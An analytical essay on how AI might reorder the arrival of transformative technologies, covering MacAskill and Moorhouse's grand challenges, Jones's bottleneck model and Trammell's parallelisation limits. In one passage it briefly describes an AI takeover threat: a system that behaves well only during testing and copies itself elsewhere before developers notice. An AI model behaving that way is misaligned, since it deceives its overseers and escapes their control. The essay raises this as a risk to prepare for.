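If one company's AI systems did nearly all biological research and the company decided what they worked on, it could have them finish the vaccine platform first. It could then wait until factories had built up stocks before allowing research that might reveal how to make a more dangerous virus. No government today could control the order so precisely. The order would matter as much as ever, but one company would be choosing it.

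*The Ethics of Creating Transformative Technologies* (2009) describes an extreme position of this kind, which holds that humans are too unreliable to be trusted with the technologies they are developing and should soon build a benevolent AI to manage the development and deployment of technology for them. Deciding which technologies to develop and deploy first would be a large part of that AI's work.

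If the technologies arrived together no matter what anyone did, controlling the AI would not help anyone set their order. People might still have excellent reasons to govern AI, but the third premise would no longer be one of them.

The argument is consistent only if the second premise means that people cannot plan the order separately from their decisions about AI. Choices about order then become part of AI governance. That is plausible, but somebody still has to make those choices. An AI that does what its owners intend cannot settle whether vaccines should come before virus research unless the owners have a view or ask it to form one. Some choices about order also come up before AI does most research. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that "AI" is not a single technology, and that the order of its applications and products is not fully inevitable. Much depends on which projects AI companies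 choose to fund.

A defender could answer that a superintelligence would work out a better order than any human committee, so people should wait and ask it. This is a good reason not to draw up detailed plans for nanotechnology now. But the argument holds only if the superintelligence is available before the first hard choice and the people in charge ask for its advice and follow it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most of the problems the Industrial Revolution caused were not about steam engines or spinning jennies. They think that questions about missile defence or space are likewise not about how to design AI. The comparison is only partly fair, because AI could help design solutions and draft laws, which a steam engine could not. But it does show that rules for a technology may not be enough to solve the problems it causes. Even with excellent rules for AI companies, countries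 would still have to agree on who may install missile defences, and when.

### Evidence that would undermine the premises

Whether AI comes first is a separate question for each technology. The clearest counterexample would be a small group making a pandemic virus with the help of a narrow AI that was strong in genome design but unable to do research in general. A long stall in AI progress would also weaken the premise that AI comes first, because ordinary research would have decades to produce some of the other technologies. The premise looks safer for nanotechnology. MacAskill and Moorhouse criticize the view but largely accept its practical advice for this technology. They expect nanotechnology to come late in the technology explosion and see limited value in preparing for it now, though they want at least some people to develop expertise.

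The premise of close arrival would be doubtful if AI accelerated some fields much more than others. If two technologies are each 20 years away at today's pace, and AI makes one field 20 times as fast and the other only twice as fast, the first technology arrives after one year and the second after ten. That leaves nine years between them, which is enough time to plan. With factors of 15 and 10, the gap would be only about eight months. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much AI shortens whole projects, including laboratory work, because measuring only the time saved at a computer would make the fields look more alike than they are.

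The main evidence about control would be how many groups have AI that can do dangerous research, and how far they lag behind the leader. It also matters whether developers can tell what their customers are working on, and whether the systems keep to the tasks that people give them. A developer that publishes a capable model for anyone to download largely gives up control over what others invent with it. Safety may conflict with fairness here. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like many people to have access to superintelligent advice, partly to stop a small group from gaining too much power, while keeping knowledge such as how to design biological weapons out of reach. If developers cannot reliably offer the advice without the dangerous knowledge, wider access will leave them with less control over what people invent.

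## The view that many challenges arrive at once and some cannot wait

A capable AI system can help with a problem only if it is ready before the problem arises. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their alternative to the all-or-nothing view on this point. They expect an intelligence explosion to raise many serious problems in quick succession. People could leave some of these to later, more capable AI, but would have to start on others before it exists.

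### What counts as a grand challenge

A grand challenge, by the exact definition in a note to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is a development whose handling changes the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. Expected value is an average over possible futures in which likelier futures count for more. The thousandth is a share of the distance between two extremes. The worse extreme is immediate, painless human extinction. The better one is a civilisation in which everyone has perfect moral motives and works with everyone else to produce the best outcome. One way to write the test is:

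EV(handled well) − EV(handled badly) ≥ 0.001 × (V_best − V_extinction)

Suppose a new technology might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources, which other people would have put to nearly ideal use. If good rules cut the chance of this from 15% to 5%, the expected gain is 0.1% of the whole range, which is just enough for the technology to qualify.

It would not count as an existential risk, because nearly all of humanity's potential would survive. The two ideas also differ over hopeless situations. If a worldwide dictatorship could in principle fall to a revolution but almost certainly never would, humanity would keep its potential but lose most of its expected value. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can still use the idea of a grand challenge by applying the test to those decades.

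### The range of challenges

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover first among the challenges. An AI system that behaved well only during testing might copy itself elsewhere before its developers noticed anything wrong, so they might not be able to recall it as a carmaker recalls a faulty model.

Highly destructive technologies are another challenge. Engineers can already build agile flying drones the size of a bumblebee, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that deadly insect-sized drones, one for every person on Earth, would all fit inside a large aircraft hangar. An industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more factories and robots with little human labour, would produce such weapons quickly. It could also enlarge nuclear arsenals by the same factor as the rest of industry.

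Their main example of concentrated power is an automated army. Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might desert them, but an army of loyal machines would remove that check. Other technologies could fix a group's values in place for a very long time. For instance, two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both later regretted signing it.

Another category is digital minds, AI systems whose interests might matter morally. Nobody knows which systems, if any, are or will be conscious, and companies would have commercial reasons to train them to deny being conscious. If people decided that these systems deserved political representation, one vote per copy would give most of the power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

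In space, the worry is that one country gets there first. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that built industry elsewhere in the Solar System could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse later estimated how large this advantage might be. *Our research*, a list of papers from Forethought, which also published the grand challenges paper, summarises their estimate as about an 85% chance that the first mover gets a big but recoverable lead and about a 5% chance that it gets a decisive one. The case for early rules on space therefore rests largely on the small chance of a decisive lead, because the stakes would be enormous.

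New competitive pressures could reward recklessness. If countries that skip safety tests grow faster, more careful countries may feel they have to skip them too. AI could also disrupt how people reason together, for example by mass-producing persuasive propaganda, though it might also help. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

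The list also includes opportunities. A century's worth of progress might more than double average incomes, and the challenge would be to share the gains. The last category is developments that nobody has imagined yet, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most developments could fall into it.

### Why decisions would not keep up

In their compressed century, which starts in 1925, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty newly independent countries form within a year. The Cuban missile crisis, which really took 13 days, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

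If people also thought, talked and travelled ten times as fast, the same history would simply finish sooner, as Bostrom noted of his universal accelerator. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version, in which technology changes at the pace it really did but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People then have about a tenth of the usual time to think about each invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it asymmetric acceleration when research speeds up but people's thinking and the schedules of their institutions do not.

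The US drug regulator, for example, must give at least 15 days' notice before its advisers meet. In 2020, they met about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the notice rule may be part of the reason. In a decade with ten times the usual progress, as much progress would happen during a one-month wait as happens in ten months now.

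The missile crisis is a weaker example than the bomb. Faster research does not make ships or diplomats move faster, so a crisis over Cuba might still have taken nearly two weeks. But it would shorten the time between a discovery and the first weapon based on it. That took about six and a half years for nuclear fission, and would take about a tenth as long in the compressed century. Crises would also come closer together, with more than one nuclear close call a year on average, so governments would have less time to learn from each before the next. Superintelligent advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

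### Problems that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave many problems to later AI. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, quotes their remark that relying on aligned superintelligence "does make sense in many cases". It uses the remark to illustrate the hope that AI will open up new answers to every political question. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's next sentence begins "But not always", and most of their argument is about the exceptions.

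Some challenges will arise before AI can help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI, since an AI-driven takeover is easier with powerful people willing to help. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it. AI that can mislead the public may also arrive before AI that can help govern such systems.

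In other cases, AI could help with a problem once it arises, but the best chance to deal with it has already passed. This can happen because early rules tend to last. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. The last significant international agreement on space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new ones by around 2027. In a paper that Forethought lists, James Tillman similarly argues that the rules companies write for the behaviour of today's models could end up governing far more capable ones, because training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations all make those rules hard to change.

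A bad rule can last as long as a good one. Tillman therefore wants companies to make later changes easier, and MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. Both measures reduce the harm from early mistakes, but they give up some of the permanence that made acting early attractive.

Time lags can also end the opportunity to act. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Politicians and chief executives also serve for years, so whoever holds office when the intelligence explosion starts may still hold it when the most important decisions come up. An election two years earlier could then matter more than any advice the winner gets from AI. Leaders also need years to learn the background to these decisions, and they will have little time for that once the explosion is under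 way.

Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China could each be first to build superintelligence, and one of them has a 20% chance of ending up with all power and resources. A guaranteed 20% share has the same expected size, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would value the guarantee more, because the first fifth of that wealth would provide most of what people want from it. Both countries could therefore gain by agreeing that the winner will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty, but they would have to agree in advance, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign.

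The argument assumes that the winner will keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such promises credible, but hope AI could help. The chance to agree might also disappear well before the race ends, since a country that becomes confident of winning will demand nearly everything.

### Changing the help itself

Early work can also change what AI can help with. People could get useful systems sooner by collecting data on a particular problem or preparing well-defined questions for the AI to work on. They could also remove obstacles to using existing systems. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing the purchasing and confidentiality rules would take time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted governments to start before AI advice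 became critical.

An AI's character matters too. An AI adviser that flatters a president could make a bad decision worse, while one that raises objections could prevent it. Companies describe how their models should behave in documents called model specifications, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want companies to use them to settle hard cases in advance. For example, if an AI is told both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders, the company should decide what the AI does when an order may be unconstitutional, and how sure the AI has to be before it refuses.

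Early decisions also affect who gets the help, which could be anyone from the heads of a few companies to the general public.

### From the order of technologies to the order of problems and help

MacAskill and Moorhouse use these conditions to sort the challenges roughly by when people should prepare for them.

| Reason to prepare now or to wait | Challenges |
|---|---|
| The challenge may arise before superintelligence can help | AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, disruption of public reasoning |
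| Some chances to act may pass before superintelligence can help | Concentration of power, competitive pressures, locked-in values, digital minds, space |
| The challenge will probably come late, so preparing now has limited value | Nanotechnology, technology for shaping people's preferences |

Preference-shaping technology would let people alter what they or their children want. For instance, a religious believer could use it to make losing their faith almost impossible.

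Bostrom compared technologies with one another, but in the newer framework the important comparison is between each challenge and the help people need to meet it. People can leave a challenge until later if they will be able to use AI that is good enough to deal with it before the challenge arises and before the last good opportunity to prepare closes. Otherwise, they can try to delay the challenge, get the AI help sooner, or do some of the work without it.

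Suppose AI systems can produce highly effective propaganda in year two, but a trustworthy tool for checking claims is not ready until year four. People would need to develop the tool sooner or prepare in other ways. If AI that can handle nanotechnology is ready in year five, and nanotechnology and brain emulation both arrive after year eight, the order of those two may hardly matter.

Bostrom had already reasoned this way about nanotechnology, treating it as the challenge and superintelligence as the help. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the reasoning to many challenges, and in their version the help arrives at different times. For example, AI might become good at designing viruses before it becomes good at drafting treaties.

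The framework also requires less forecasting than a complete order of technologies. Ordering ten challenges means settling all 45 pairs, while the framework needs only ten comparisons of when a challenge arrives and when help for it arrives, plus a judgement about when each window closes. These are still difficult, but a planner who cannot say whether nanotechnology will precede brain emulation might reasonably think that a new treaty will take longer to negotiate than AI will take to become dangerous.

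This view also partly answers the swamping argument. AI will soon surpass the results of five years of searching for drugs by hand, but it cannot go back and change who won an election or what two rivals agreed before either was ahead.

Delay is useful when people expect good help to arrive soon after the challenge. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without widespread approval. This would leave time to consult a superintelligence about how to share out other star systems. The agreement has to come before the first launch, because a probe travelling at close to the speed of light would be hard to stop.

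### Objections

The list does not rank the challenges, though a government with a limited budget will want to know which deserve the most money. The early and late categories help somewhat, but five of the challenges have opportunities that might close early, and there is no guidance on whether space should get more attention than digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly avoid the problem by recommending measures that help with many challenges at once, such as better forecasting tools and more competent decision-makers. These should also help with unforeseen problems, but they are less useful where a challenge needs its own treaty or experts.

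The threshold of one part in a thousand cannot provide the missing ranking, because nobody can measure it. Its definition uses the probabilities that an idealised observer would assign and the correct theory of value, and no real government has either. The risk reduction needed to reach the threshold also depends heavily on how good the future is likely to be. If people who avoid extinction go on to create a future worth half of the ideal one, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points just reaches the threshold. If they create one worth only 1% of the ideal, the cut has to be ten percentage points. Two people who agree about every risk could therefore disagree by a factor of fifty about how much reduction is enough.

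The definition still helps explain what a grand challenge is, but it does little to show whether a particular development is one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, MacAskill describes two ways of finding candidates. One is to imagine the changes that a decade of very rapid progress would bring and look for the problems they would create. The other is to start from a very good future and reason backwards to the ways people could miss it. Both methods depend on what he can imagine, and the second also depends on what he considers good.

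Many people who worry about AI takeover object instead that the list draws attention away from alignment. If people lose control of AI, their plans for sharing out space will not matter. How far this weakens the case for other work depends on how likely takeover is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can expect such plans to matter in 90% of futures. At 60%, they matter in 40%, so the work is a little less than half as valuable. At 99%, they matter in only 1%, and preventing anyone from building superintelligence becomes far more urgent than deciding how to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat takeover as a substantial risk but not a near certainty, and their broad list makes sense only on a view of that kind.

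Even people who focus on AI takeover have to consider some of the other challenges, because a measure against one can worsen another. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but it would give a few people great power. Giving AI systems legal rights might make them less inclined to rebel, but it could rule out some methods of aligning them.

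Attention is still limited. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill asks the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, to expand well beyond traditional AI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of intellectual work. He suggests neglected problems such as AI welfare, the character of AI systems, persuasion and concentration of power. Unless the movement also grows, some people who would otherwise have worked on alignment will work on these problems instead.

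*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (last edited in March 2026) accepts that these problems are grave but rejects research, the usual way of working on them. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, research is unlikely to settle questions such as what people owe to AI systems, since philosophers have made very little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years. There are also several such problems, and failing to solve any one could be catastrophic. If research had an independent 50% chance of solving each of five problems in time, the chance of solving all five would be only about 3%.

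This objection is strongest against the proposals on digital minds, where MacAskill and Moorhouse say the most important work now is research. It matters less for treaties, rules on who can use AI, or the choice of responsible leaders, because these do not depend on settling deep philosophical questions.

The essay also considers using human-level AI to solve the philosophical problems before anyone builds superintelligence. But AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, so an intelligence explosion could start before AI can help with these problems. Training an AI to do excellent philosophy is difficult because people cannot reliably judge the results. Experts can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but may not be able to tell whether he was better than Hume. If this is right, digital minds are a challenge that arises before AI can help, as well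 as one where the chance to act ends early. The essay favours pausing AI development, with doubts about whether a pause is achievable.

One reader commented that a superintelligence with good values would probably solve the other problems itself. The essay's author replied that people use "alignment" to mean either building an AI that works out what is right and acts on it, or building one that does what people want. Nearly all current work has the second aim. Such an AI might give excellent ethical advice that its owners ignore. The essay points out that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree it is wrong.

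Sorting challenges into early and late is also a matter of judgement, and the categories are too broad for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list atomically precise manufacturing among highly destructive technologies, which they say could arise early, but they expect nanotechnology to come late. They also treat preference-shaping as a way of locking in values, another category they want people to prepare for now. A category can contain both early and late technologies, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not estimate when nanotechnology will arrive, and they mention synthetic biology as one possible route to it. If AI speeds up synthetic biology more than they expect, nanotechnology could arrive when hardly anyone has prepared for it.

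They recommend having at least a few experts on every challenge and being ready to change plans quickly. They add that much of the preparation would waste few resources if it proved unnecessary, and compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. The same reasoning could justify more work on nanotechnology than they recommend, since a small effort there would also be a form of insurance.

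*Preparing despite uncertainty* argues that even if AGI does not arrive this decade, the grand challenges will appear in weaker but still dangerous forms. This makes the timing seem less critical, since early preparation would also be useful on a slower timetable. The argument is easy to believe for AI persuasion and autonomous weapons, which already exist, but much harder to believe for the settlement of other stars.

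## The view that bottlenecks will keep arrivals apart

People who want to govern only AI and people who want to prepare for many challenges at once both assume that AI will bring powerful technologies within a few years of one another. Some economists doubt this, arguing that research includes bottlenecks, meaning tasks that AI cannot do or speed up, and that these will continue to limit the pace of research however good AI becomes at everything else. If they are right, two technologies that would have arrived twenty years apart without AI might still arrive ten years apart, and governments could deal with one before the other.

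### Research as a set of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much progress a laboratory gets for each dollar it spends. He breaks research into tasks. For a cancer drug, these include finding the mutation behind the tumour, working out the structure of the protein it affects, searching for a compound that disrupts the process, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. In his model, people can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them.

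The pace of progress then depends on three quantities:

- the share of tasks that machines do
- how good machines are at those tasks, relative to what they cost
- the strength of the bottlenecks, θ (theta), which determines how far the weakest tasks hold back the rest

If r is how much of each task the laboratory gets done, the outputs combine like this:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

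When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and high output on one task can make up for low output on another. When θ is 0, extra output on one task always helps, but by less and less. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this form when they combine thinking with laboratories. When θ is below 0, more output on one task can raise the overall rate only up to a ceiling. For example, if θ is −1 and two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, making one of them infinitely productive only doubles the overall rate.

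A value of −1 makes the tasks behave like the legs of a journey. Their times add up, so making one leg instantaneous saves only the time that leg took. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer.

### Ceilings for infinitely capable AI

Now suppose that machines become infinitely good at every task they do. The most that progress can speed up is

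ceiling = [h × (1 − s)]^((1 − θ)/θ)

where s is the share of research spending that goes on machines today and h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. Jones sets s at one third, because labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures. With θ at −1, the exponent is −2.

For example, a project might now take 30 days. At this value of θ, a laboratory that divides its budget well splits time between machine and human tasks in the same proportion as money, so machine tasks take 10 days and human tasks take 20. If machines become perfect at the tasks they already do, the 10 days disappear. The laboratory can also spend its machine budget on more people, who finish their part 1.5 times as fast. The project then takes 13⅓ days, so progress is 2.25 times as fast.

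If AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 15 days of human work remain. That work used to cost half the budget. Spending the whole budget on it cuts the project to 7.5 days, which makes progress four times as fast. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, two days of human work remain. The whole budget is 15 times what that work used to cost, so the project takes about three hours and progress is 225 times as fast.

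The table applies the formula to these cases and to weaker bottlenecks. The third column shows how long a twenty-year gap would last if both fields sped up this much at once and stayed at that speed.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling with θ = −1 | Twenty-year gap with θ = −1 | Ceiling with θ = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 8.9 years | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 5 years | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.2 years | 27 |
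| 90% | 225 | about a month | 3,375 |

Jones thinks even a 2.25-fold rise may be too high for the first case, because AI cannot replace particle accelerators, buildings or electricity. If AI is perfect at only half of the machine tasks and people still do all of theirs, progress rises just 1.44-fold.

Automating more tasks does little either if the machines don't improve. If machines do half of all tasks today and take over the rest without getting better on average, progress again rises only 2.25-fold. Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the jump that came with the Industrial Revolution. With θ at −1, a tenfold gain is impossible until AI takes over about half of the tasks people do now. If it takes over 60% of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80% only about ten times. Amodei's millions of AI geniuses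 would therefore fall short of a tenfold gain in any field where people still had to do more than half of their present tasks.

These figures are for the first effect of better AI. As a field advances, new ideas usually become harder to find, so later gains would probably be smaller.

The ceilings also assume that spending more can speed up the remaining tasks. In the 90% case, the laboratory does two days of work in three hours by putting 15 times as many resources into it. That may be possible if the work is reading microscope slides, but not if it is waiting for a tumour to grow in a mouse. If more spending cannot speed up the remaining tasks at all, the ceilings fall to their square roots, and even the 90% case allows only a 15-fold gain.

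### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results are very sensitive to θ, so their reliability depends on how well θ is known. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found negative values in all of them, with a median near −1. But they compared teams of different people, not laboratories with better or worse machines. Their results show that a weak colleague holds back a strong one. Jones extends this by analogy to AI, but a slow experiment may not hold back a brilliant AI to the same degree.

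Jones supports the analogy with a few examples. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not grown millions of times faster. Computers also transformed parts of particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for people. He also suggests asking whether one mistake ruins the whole result, as it can with a rocket. If so, θ is zero or lower.

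The computing examples are good evidence that a huge gain in one narrow task achieves little by itself. They are weaker evidence about AI that can take on most tasks at once, since no past computer could choose the research question, write the program and interpret the answer. Jones agrees that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them. His model puts a low limit on the gains from AI with a narrow range and a very high one on the gains from AI that does nearly everything.

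The ceiling can also keep rising as AI automates more tasks. It is 225 when 90% of human tasks are automated and 22,500 at 99%. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, but the simulation shows that low automation outside software need not stop growth from accelerating.

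Higher output can also pay for more of whatever is scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which a richer economy buys more computing power and collects more data, which might relieve the shortages that had slowed AI research. Extra spending would do more to relieve a shortage of computer chips than to speed up a study that has to follow mice over their whole lives.

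### Research that has to happen in order

Jones's ceilings disappear once AI does every task. Phil Trammell, the economist whose doubt about parallel research MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a note, thinks a limit could remain even then. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from a difference between making goods and finding ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery.

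More researchers help only if the work can be divided into different useful pieces and the results combined. Trammell gives the example of a factory where engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply. Adding any number of today's engineers will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them all at the same time.

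Historically, he thinks, researchers have usually been scarcer. Automation could reverse that by multiplying the number of AI researchers very quickly. He distinguishes three cases for what happens next:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual forecast of an explosion stands.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
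- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

For the order of technologies, the cases differ in whether the gaps between arrivals keep shrinking. In the third case, if automation makes progress five times as fast, technologies that would have arrived twenty years apart arrive four years apart, and this holds for later technologies as well as earlier ones. Four years is enough to pass a law or build a vaccine factory. In the first case, the gaps keep shrinking, so governments have the least time to prepare for the technologies that arrive last.

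Trammell gives two reasons why even AI research might run into this limit. First, training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each takes as long as before unless the chips get faster. Second, a million AI researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating one another's plans. This should be much easier for them than for people, since copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this.

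He still thinks that automating research will probably cause an explosion. AI systems may become individually smarter as well as more numerous, and developers may learn to make them think less alike. At present, copies of a model share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody knows which case is right, because researchers have barely studied how fast parallelisation technology improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The limit would be the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit moves.

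### Whether AI can redesign the experiments

In response to worries about scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would choose experiments far better than people do and replace some with simulations. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) develops this argument in the case of AI research, where the scarce input is computing power for experiments.

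The note starts with the case against its own view. Economists' estimates of a parameter like Jones's θ, for labour and physical capital in the wider economy, range from about −1.2 to −0.15. If the same values hold for AI research, and thinking and computing count equally, unlimited thinking with a fixed stock of computers would make progress between 2 and 100 times as fast. With an estimate for American manufacturing, −0.4, progress would be at most about six times as fast.

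Forethought thinks these values understate what AI could do. The estimates typically come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Bottlenecks also tend to look weaker over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people gradually invent production methods that suit the resources they have. Fast AI systems might reorganise their research in this way within days or weeks.

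The most specific argument is that when AI algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments on models close in size to the largest ones matter. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. Algorithmic progress did not slow over that period, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

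Forethought therefore estimates that the parameter is between −0.2 and 0, which implies a ceiling of about 30 or higher. It still gives only a 10–40% chance that improvements in AI software, without more hardware, will match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation within a year.

The direct evidence is thin. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. That suggests talent matters a great deal, but the respondents had never seen such a company. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to fit two models of how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. The question was still open when Chan and colleagues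 reviewed the evidence in 2026.

People who build AI also disagree about which parts of the work would remain for people. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter post, argues that AI research relies on poking around in data and following hunches, and that faster coding will not replace this. A reader answered that an AI able to beat people at AI research as a whole would be better at the messy parts too. In Jones's terms, they disagree about how much of the human work AI will take over, and they could eventually check who is right.

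None of this carries over easily to laboratory science. Better algorithms let researchers run AI experiments with less compute, but researchers who understand mice better still have to wait for them to grow. Simulations might replace some of the mice, and both sides cite AlphaFold on this point. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to show that computation can in some ways replace a vast amount of laboratory work. Jones uses it to show that an enormous gain in finding protein structures has, by itself, done little to speed up drug design. Both can be right, because finding a protein's structure is only one of many tasks in designing a drug.

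### The average field or the slowest one

Jones thinks bottlenecks apply a second time when the economy combines the results of all the research fields. As a product becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so the things that have not become cheap make up a larger share. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967. Similarly, if every cancer were cured, people would still die of heart disease or dementia, so a large gain in lifespan requires progress on many diseases.

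This contradicts the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that overall progress follows the average field and that the slowest fields do not limit it. If AI makes one of ten equally important fields 100 times as fast and leaves the other nine unchanged, the ordinary average rises to 10.9 times the old pace, and MacAskill and Moorhouse could say the world makes a century's worth of progress in a decade. But if the fields combine as Jones's tasks do, with θ at −1, the economy's progress speeds up by only 11%.

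The right average depends on what one wants to measure. The ordinary average is reasonable for the number of important new inventions, but Jones has the better case on living standards. This is a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse, because their equation measures a century of progress by how much an economy can produce from given labour and capital, and the second bottleneck would affect that measure. But Jones doesn't estimate how strong the bottleneck is, and the slow fields would hold back the economy much less if θ were closer to zero.

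Neither average shows the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose the one fast field is the design of dangerous viruses, and the tools for it were twenty years away but now arrive in about ten weeks. A vaccine platform in one of the slow fields is still 15 years away. Without AI, the platform would have come five years before the virus-design tools, but now it comes almost 15 years after them. Economic growth would rise only slightly, from, say, 1.8% a year to 2%, so a government that watched only economic statistics would have no warning.

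So bottlenecks can keep arrivals apart and still put them in a bad order, as in this example, where the 15-year gap is the dangerous period. Long gaps do leave time to act, which weakens the argument that everything will arrive too close together for anyone to plan. But that time helps only if the protective technology comes first or people can speed it up.

Bottlenecks also depend on what a person is trying to achieve, even within one field. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists steps that can take months or longer: peer review, agreements to share data and materials, and approvals for research on people, animals and pathogens. A university developing a vaccine has to go through most of them, but someone secretly making a pathogen can ignore them.

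Small differences in what AI can automate could greatly change when technologies arrive. Suppose two technologies are each twenty years away, and AI becomes perfect at its tasks in both fields. With θ at −1, the technology arrives in about a month in a field where AI takes over 90% of human tasks, and in five years where it takes over 25%. If automation in the slower field later reaches 90% too, the remaining work there also speeds up, so the gap between the two arrivals could be shorter than it first seemed.

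A planner would therefore want Jones's three quantities for each technology separately. Jones points to the PaperBench benchmark, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually graded tasks. In 2025, the best AI system could replicate 21% of the research, though newer systems will have made that figure out of date. The same approach could work for vaccine development or pathogen detection if researchers included the laboratory steps and tested how speeding up only some steps affects the whole project.

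## Which technologies would speed up most

AI could reverse the order of two technologies by speeding up one field of research much more than another. Suppose one technology is 40 years away at today's pace and another is only ten years away. If AI sped up research on the first 225-fold and on the second fourfold, which are Jones's ceilings for 90% and 25% automation, the first would arrive in about nine weeks and the second in two and a half years. The 40-year and ten-year figures are invented and the speedups are ceilings, so real technologies are unlikely to move this far.

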